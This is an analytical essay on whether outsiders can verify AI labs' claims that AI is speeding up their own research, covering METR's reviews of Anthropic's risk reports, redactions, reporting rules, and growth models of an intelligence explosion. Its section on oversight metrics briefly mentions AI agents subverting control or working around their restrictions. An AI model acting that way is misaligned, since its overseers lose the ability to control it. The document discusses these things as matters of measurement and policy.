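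A more direct check would be to take a random sample of changes that Anthropic merged in 2024 and 2026, and have engineers who don't know the dates judge how much each one accomplished. They might guess the dates by recognising Claude's style, but they could still tell whether eight times as much code accomplished close to eight times as much.

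## Can outsiders check the laboratories' claims about automated research?

Only Anthropic can run that comparison, or give someone else access to its codebase to do so. Most claims about automated research have the same problem, because the company that makes them also holds the evidence. The best test so far of how well outsiders can check such claims involves one that Anthropic made in August 2026, that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR checked the claim against internal data and doubted it, and Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published.

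### A threshold at twice the speed

The claim matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the threshold covers acceleration the company's specialists either observe or expect, so Anthropic can cross it before progress has doubled.

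Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and the meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the baseline. Two years of progress in one year suggests a comparison with the company's past pace, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using METR's estimate that AI causes 80% of the increase in the rate of progress.

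| What is compared | If progress is 1.9 times the old rate | If progress is 2.2 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| The current rate with the old rate | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| The old rate plus AI's contribution with the old rate | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| The current rate with what it would be without AI's contribution | 1.61 | 1.77 |

At 2.2 times the old rate, Anthropic would be over the threshold if it compared itself with its past, but under it if it counted only what AI had added. To check the claim, an outsider therefore needs the data behind it and needs to know which comparison the company used.

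### The staff survey in the February report

METR had already reviewed an earlier version of Anthropic's argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

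METR changed its mind because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. Its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nobody says yes. Even if the company chose the 20 at random, that result would not be very surprising if up to about 14% of all its staff thought the model could. A yes-or-no answer also wouldn't show whether an employee works 10% faster with the model or three times as fast.

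METR found a similar gap in the overall argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. One answer would hardly matter in a large survey, but in the hypothetical survey of 20, counting it as a yes would raise the plausible upper limit from about 14% to about 22%.

METR's review led Anthropic to plan corrections to its report, and METR then wrote a second version that took them into account. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the company had not adequately supported its case. The planned changes would improve the report's wording, but they could not make up for a weak survey.

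### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had passed nearly all of its best task-based tests. The company can therefore no longer use those tests to argue that a model is too weak to speed up research much. It has to estimate the speed-up directly, which is much harder.

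*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's claim about how much AI has sped up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

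METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data on one of the company's leading indicators. Rodriguez presents the figure as the result of running Anthropic's private numbers, but Brinsa makes clear that it comes from a single indicator, so it isn't an overall estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR has a point, because the public statement was misleading even though it was compatible with the private estimate. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old rate, far too little for anyone to measure. If an estimate of 1.97 is equally likely to be too high or too low, the true figure has almost an even chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, which makes the chance smaller, but readers could not tell from the public wording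 that the estimate was so close to 2.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Both judgments can be true because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

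METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a four-month delay misses about as much progress as an eight-month delay would have before.

The public version might also have received no outside check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review, but thezvi noted in August that it had not requested one. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had invited it in for a separate study of acceleration.

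### Anthropic changes its position

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to the US financial regulator. According to Playtech, citing Gizmodo, the company warned in the 2 November version of this description that it might be approaching the threshold, then indicated in the 10 November version that the threshold should be considered reached.

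Rodriguez reports that the company based this on what it expected from its next models and on the current pace of progress. The company said it was evaluating the implications but did not announce what it would do. Playtech reports that the policy provides for more monitoring of what models do, stronger infrastructure security and more intensive testing. It also reports that the founders told investors that safe development might require slower progress.

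The filing supports METR's view that the threshold was close, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Anthropic and METR used much of the same data. It also doesn't establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic could have been below it then and above it in November, especially since its expectations for future models count toward crossing it.

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its research has accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Investors might therefore welcome news of acceleration. But crossing the threshold brings expensive duties, and a company that calls for slower progress may not want to advertise that its own pace has doubled. False statements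 in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, which is probably a better reason to trust the November admission than a general belief in the company's honesty.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The conditions on METR's access varied between projects. For a lightweight review in October of a different part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made only minor changes after its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had far less sensitive material to reveal.

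For the study of acceleration, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

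In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision but was still assessing it.

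This is a reasonable defence of some redactions. METR's full analysis estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, data and better algorithms. If most of it came from one way of using data more efficiently, even publishing that share as a percentage would show competitors where to look. The defence is weaker for details that wouldn't help anyone train a model, such as how far METR's staff disagreed about the overall speed-up. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material was of each kind.

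thezvi credits Anthropic with allowing the study and would accept the redactions if the report could not have appeared without them, but wanted fewer of them. The newsletter also backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which would legally compel it to hand over documents. This partly answers McCandlish, because lawmakers could read the evidence in confidence without giving it to competitors. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of it, and a leak would do the damage he fears.

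### What readers have to take on trust

The redactions have already made it hard to settle a disagreement about the pace of progress. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord puts progress at only about 1.4 times the old rate after allowing for a one-time jump in scores at Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the scores were just the only part of the analysis Anthropic had not redacted. That may well be true, but Ord and other outsiders can't examine those reasons.

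Readers also have to trust that Anthropic showed METR a fair sample of the evidence. METR saw internal surveys, code statistics and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. But according to METR's account, which thezvi reproduces, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic employees spent substantial time collecting data, analyzing it and commenting on the work. They were probably the best people to help, but METR would have had trouble noticing anything they left out or overlooked.

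METR's judgment matters too because, by its own account, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR's final view is more reliable than its earlier ones.

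METR's independence is easier to assess. ETV Bharat reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A harsh report could put that access at risk. In this case METR contradicted Anthropic's public wording, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so there is little sign that it tried to please Anthropic or confirm its own views.

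Outsiders can still check some claims. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies', and Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His check is useful because he didn't need Anthropic's permission. However, outsiders can't tell from public scores how much of the progress AI caused or what Anthropic's unreleased models can do.

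### Would mandatory reporting help?

OpenAI has proposed requiring companies to report indicators of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Companies now report voluntarily and choose when to publish and which measures to use. A legal requirement would produce figures from every company on a fixed schedule, including companies that would never invite METR to review them, and could include penalties for false figures.

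A company could comply with the law and still mislead, as the factor-of-two claim shows. If the law required companies to say only whether research had doubled in speed, a company with an estimate of 1.97 could answer no. A better rule would require the central estimate, the range of uncertainty and the comparison used. Anthropic's private report already contained the central estimate, so complying need not require new research.

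Definitions would need just as much care, since OpenAI's two reports treat human help differently. Companies could also raise their success rates by giving agents easier work. If regulators froze the definitions to prevent this, the indicators might become outdated as the work changed. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would have the same weakness if each company measured its own models on its own data.

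### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could examine the evidence behind such figures. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. McCandlish stresses that METR's study of acceleration began before this commitment and was separate from it, but he sees the study as an example of why such evaluators are a good idea.

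An evaluator who stays for a year could see whether a team that reports a tenfold gain finishes its projects sooner. They could also compare a draft public report with the private one before publication, which might have caught the August wording. METR's changing view of the bottlenecks is another reason for longer stays, because an assessment that ended a few weeks earlier might have reached a different conclusion.

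Access alone would not let the public check a company's claims if the company could still remove the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work. Those terms will matter because a company could end an arrangement it disliked, choose a friendlier evaluator or keep sensitive discussions out of the channels that evaluators can read. Evaluators who work beside the staff for years may also come to share their assumptions. A legal right of access would help if a company tried to end an arrangement, but it would not keep evaluators from adopting the staff's assumptions.

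Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to embed evaluators, but not to slow down unilaterally. An evaluator with full access might therefore report that the company was moving too fast but be unable to make it slow down.

### Metrics for automation and oversight

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose metrics that track not only speed but also whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research and whether people can still oversee the work. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If agents write ten times as many experiments while the same people check them, the gap can grow even if the agents make no more mistakes per experiment.

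The table covers some of the metrics. The ways in which each could mislead are partly inferred from the problems with earlier measurements.

| Metric | What it could reveal | How it could mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparisons of work with and without AI | Whether AI speeds up the same tasks | Staff keep the tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial |
| Staff surveys | Which teams feel the largest gains | People misjudge their own speed |
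| Researchers' use of time | Whether people now spend their days checking AI's work | Time logged as checking may involve little scrutiny |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices | A person may approve every suggestion without thinking |
| Retrospective checks of oversight | How many errors reviewers missed | A second reviewer may miss the same errors |
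| Incidents in which AI subverts control | Whether agents work around their restrictions | A company that looks less hard finds fewer incidents |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to computing | A larger training run raises it without more automation |

The problem with capital share is that it can rise even if people do exactly the same work as before. A company that spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on computing has a capital share of 70% of its research spending. If it triples its computing budget to $2.1 billion for a larger training run, the share rises to 87.5%.

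Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is perfect and recommend reading several together. If AI made more high-stakes decisions while retrospective checks found more defects in its work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. They consider surveys and headcounts fairly easy to collect, whereas randomised comparisons and retrospective checks take much more effort. The easy measures are also among the weakest evidence, and a company with no outside pressure would probably choose them.

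For commercially sensitive figures, they recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals or averages for the industry. This would answer part of McCandlish's objection, but an average can hide the company that is progressing fastest. If two companies were progressing at 1.1 times their old rates and a third at 2.6 times, the average would be 1.6, and the public would not learn that one company had more than doubled its rate. With only three companies, each could also subtract its own figure from a published total and learn the sum of the other two.

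Regulators would therefore need to see each company's figures even if the public did not. They would also need someone to check those figures against internal records. Embedded evaluators could do this if the law gave them access and let them report directly to the regulator. A company could then keep its methods secret from its competitors without also deciding what evidence the government sees.

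## Could AI research done by AI keep speeding itself up?

If AI has made a laboratory's research twice as fast, the pace could double again, level off or fall back. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard model originally built to explain growth in whole economies, and much of the debate is about which numbers to put into it.

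### The standard model

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips. Its software efficiency, A, describes how much it gets out of them, so if A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. E is the total research effort. The growth rate of A, in per cent per month for example, is:

Growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by only 1.4, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time A doubles.

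While people do the research, a company has to keep adding staff just to maintain its pace. Once AI does all of it, E rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives:

Growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if λ/β is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

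Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since A measures how many researchers the company can run, not how clever they are. He sees the model as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### A ratio above 1 and a ratio below it

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a ratio of about 1.4. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The table compares their case with an invented one in which λ is 0.7 and β is 1.

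| Doubling of A | Months it takes, ratio 1.4 | Months it takes, ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Sixth | 1.2 | 12.7 |
| All six | 15 | 48 |

Both companies end up with software 64 times as efficient, but one needs 15 months and the other four years. Chan and colleagues calculate that with the higher ratio, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

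If the doubling times kept shrinking like this, A would become infinite after 19 months. The pattern has to break before then, and Ord thinks this may well happen because each round of improvement takes time. By the fifth doubling in the table, efficiency doubles in about six weeks, while a long training run takes three months or more.

If each generation of AI took three months to build, and successive generations improved efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year. This pattern is much faster than exponential growth, but efficiency would still be finite on every date. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth but not a dramatic speed-up. Companies could also shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining or by making training more efficient, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much shorter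 they can make it.

### How well do we know the ratio?

When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles twice while the number of researchers doubles once, the ratio is 2. Ho and Whitfill used past data to estimate the ratio for three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1.

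Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concluded that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. They measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out engineers and researchers in neighbouring fields. In the example above, the ratio would be about 1.3 if the true workforce had tripled instead of doubling, and 1 if it had quadrupled.

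Computing power is probably a bigger problem. It grew very quickly during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an adjustment that attributes about two thirds of research effort to compute and one third to labour. If only labour grows, the effective return is then about a third as large. That puts it below 1, since even a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6.

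Other errors push the estimates down. Most of the estimates leave out progress after pretraining, such as better use of tools. They also treat more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers, although a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

The value of 1.40 for λ also looks odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Ord describes λ as at most 1 because of duplication and coordination problems. A λ this high could be another sign that the effects of compute are being counted as effects of researchers. The value of λ also affects the timing, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on whether their ratio is above 1. Halving λ to 0.70 and β to 0.505 leaves the ratio unchanged, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last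 instead of 76%. Progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of about a year and a half.

### What if the chips run short?

AI labour could become extremely plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, those chips could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ.

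Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If all the researchers have to wait for the same chips, having ten thousand times as many of them may achieve little.

Economists describe this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that the ease of replacing one input with the other stays the same throughout. With equal weights for compute, K, and labour, L, it is:

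Effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute (K) and labour (L) are both 1 today. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is 1, they replace each other perfectly, and the further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcer input limits effort. If ρ is −1 and labour is unlimited, L^ρ falls to zero, so with K fixed at 1, effort is (½)^(−1), or 2. If ρ is −0.5, effort is (½)^(−2), or 4.

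| AI labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 15 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly gives a ceiling of about 30 for ρ = −0.2. The ceiling is hard to determine from current experience. As the first row shows, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 2.3 if the ceiling is 4 and by 3.2 if there is no ceiling, and existing measurements can barely distinguish the two.

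A ceiling on effort also limits how long progress can keep accelerating, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and effort can never exceed four times today's level. Once software is four times as efficient, a given amount of effort produces a quarter of the growth it does today, so progress is at best as fast as it is now. With a ceiling of 32 times today's effort, the acceleration could last until software was up to 32 times as efficient. Both results assume that the company never adds more chips.

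The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −1, it is 2 with equal weights, 4 if compute has a weight of one quarter, and 1.33 if compute has a weight of three quarters. A laboratory that is short of researchers relative to its chips therefore has more to gain from AI labour than one that is short of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the CES function. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues read the limited data as implying that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms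 wouldn't solve this, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion. But researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might help them do this better.

A company could narrow this down with an experiment that gives some teams extra researchers, others extra compute and others both, then compares their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

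### What does a twofold speed-up rule out?

Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as a year before, and METR's estimates imply that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights, a ρ of −2 would limit research effort to 1.4 times its level without AI. If progress rises in proportion to effort, as it does when λ is 1, a factor of 1.7 rules out a limit that low. A limit of 2 would still be possible, but Anthropic would already have achieved most of the gain it allows.

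The evidence may also rule out a ρ of −1. Part of the old progress came from growing training compute, which METR has ruled out as a cause of the acceleration. If software improvements supplied half of the old progress, AI's extra contribution of 0.72 came on top of 0.5. Software progress would then be 1.22 / 0.5, or about 2.4 times as fast as without AI's contribution. That is above the ceiling of 2 for a ρ of −1, so that value would be too pessimistic.

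But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, which is well below a ceiling of 2. Even the higher figure of 2.4 is below a ceiling of 4. The speed-up is therefore good evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks, but we can't infer from it whether a milder one will appear later.

### Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale

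Compute could limit progress even if AI researchers needed no experiments, because some algorithms help large models a great deal but small ones very little. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements in pretraining were of this kind.

The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, so doubling A is as good as doubling the compute. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative:

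Capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 10 and A is 5, capability is 50. Improving the algorithms until A is 10 raises capability to 100. Improving them further, until A is 1,000, leaves it at 100 because the training runs are too small to benefit. If the company then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. Under these assumptions, a million AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new data centres to benefit fully from them.

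Past data would also be misleading. Researchers would have seen years of rapid algorithmic progress that happened only because compute was growing, and might wrongly expect it to continue on a fixed number of chips.

But researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they were looking for them. With compute growing every year, a company has little reason to study how to get the most from a small training run. If AI researchers had to work with fixed compute, they might focus on methods that suit it, as some academic laboratories already do. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could be part of an argument for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

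### Davidson's three stages

Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A week after METR published its findings, Davidson explained in *Updates from METR report* (2026) how they had changed his view of each stage.

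The link from **capability to labour** turned out to be much stronger than he had thought. A moderate rise in the models' index scores had greatly increased the amount of research labour AI could supply, adjusted for quality.

**Labour to effort** is the stage where compute could become a bottleneck. Davidson argues that extra labour made progress about twice as fast, without faster growth in compute. He thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but not bottlenecks that appear later, which he always found more plausible. His argument holds only if compute for both experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, but METR's published conclusion covers only training.

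**Effort to capability** looks slightly stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should therefore raise their estimate of this stage instead, since something made progress faster. The accounting is right, but the gain from a new training method might be temporary, which would make it weak evidence of how easy the next improvements will be.

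Davidson now finds an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but thinks it "still could go either way." He expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating, and thinks society can't handle that pace either.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify a similar loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can drive it without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. An acceleration meets their test if one extra point on the ECI leads to at least one more.

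1. An extra point makes AI more useful and raises research effort by some percentage, which they treat as the unknown.
2. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency each grew about threefold a year. They therefore assume that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
3. Each extra 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
4. If a point raises effort by 15%, efficiency also rises by about 15%, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about one point.

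The threshold is therefore 15% more research effort per point. To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

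At 9%, an extra point leads to about 0.6 more, which leads to about 0.35 more, and so on. The gains shrink each round and total about 2.4 points, including the original. So a loop can amplify progress considerably without sustaining itself.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, since Cunningham and colleagues doubt that staff were four times as productive. But the figure covers more than a year, and they think the benefit of each extra point is increasing. Chan and colleagues rely on this work and similarly conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it.

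Later figures from Anthropic suggest that the threshold is still some way off. METR's estimate of the speed-up implies a gain of about 28.5 points in a year if the earlier rate was 15 points a year. If each point raised research effort by 15%, effort would have risen more than 50-fold in that year. Even the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is far smaller. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index differs from the ECI and the latest points may have helped much more than the earlier ones.

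The threshold could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that counts every stage of training and finds algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If effort grew only threefold a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

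In a METR note (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered several reasons an acceleration might fade, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### More apple pickers or taller ones?

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest why a company with twice as many AI researchers might not get twice the research effort, contrary to what the standard model assumes. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, the agents have found the easier improvements. Ten robots that can each reach two metres clear the lower branches faster than one, but they still can't reach the apples at the top.

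METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, fits this description. People had already made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, according to The Decoder, and the agents started from a highly optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

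This suggests that running more copies of the same agent adds less and less, while a more capable agent can find ideas that the old one missed. A company would then need better AI researchers to keep progress accelerating, and couldn't rely on more efficient software that only lets it run more of them. But the test covers one heavily studied problem, and agents might find more easy improvements in a laboratory's less polished code.

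Progress could also come in spurts if AI were good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if the chips already run at 50% of their theoretical speed, even perfect code can only double their speed. Rapid progress in the code would look like the start of an explosion and then stop, unless AI learned to improve the other parts.

### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months, according to the report as quoted by thezvi. METR was not confident in this assessment and warned that it may be missing important bottlenecks.

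This is the best outside evidence on the question, because METR saw data that economists have to guess at. Davidson also counts it as evidence that progress doesn't depend heavily on larger training runs. But progress can continue without getting faster, so the absence of a bottleneck to progress doesn't rule out a bottleneck to acceleration. METR did observe no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Still, a 12-month outlook can't rule out a limit that appears in the second year.

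METR's list also leaves out two of the frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers a company has. They found only indirect evidence on the first and no direct evidence on the second. A theoretical study they cite shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks stay hard to automate, but nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to a software-driven explosion, and that the stakes justify preparing for one now.

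Compute can also grow. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the effect of the software loop. If an extra point of capability leads to 0.6 more through better software, the chips bought with extra revenue only have to add 0.4 for the gains to sustain themselves. But factories and data centres take years to build, and at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. An acceleration that relied on new chips would therefore be much slower than one driven by software alone.

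## How have AGI forecasts changed in response?

METR's report on Anthropic led some forecasters to change their dates for automated AI research by years within a week. Davidson thought the report made an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely, but he saw much stronger evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had expected. AI was already better at research than he had realised, and it was improving faster. Most published forecasts are about when automation or AGI will arrive, with dates from 2027 to 2050.

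### What each forecast predicts

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. It defines three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
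- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's report. Jack Clark of Anthropic has forecast full recursive self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

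Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running AGI questions, each with nearly 2,000 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It asks the same question of a separate group of "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records on other topics.

| Forecast | Made | What has to happen | Median date or probability |
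|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a better successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | October 2032 |
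| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

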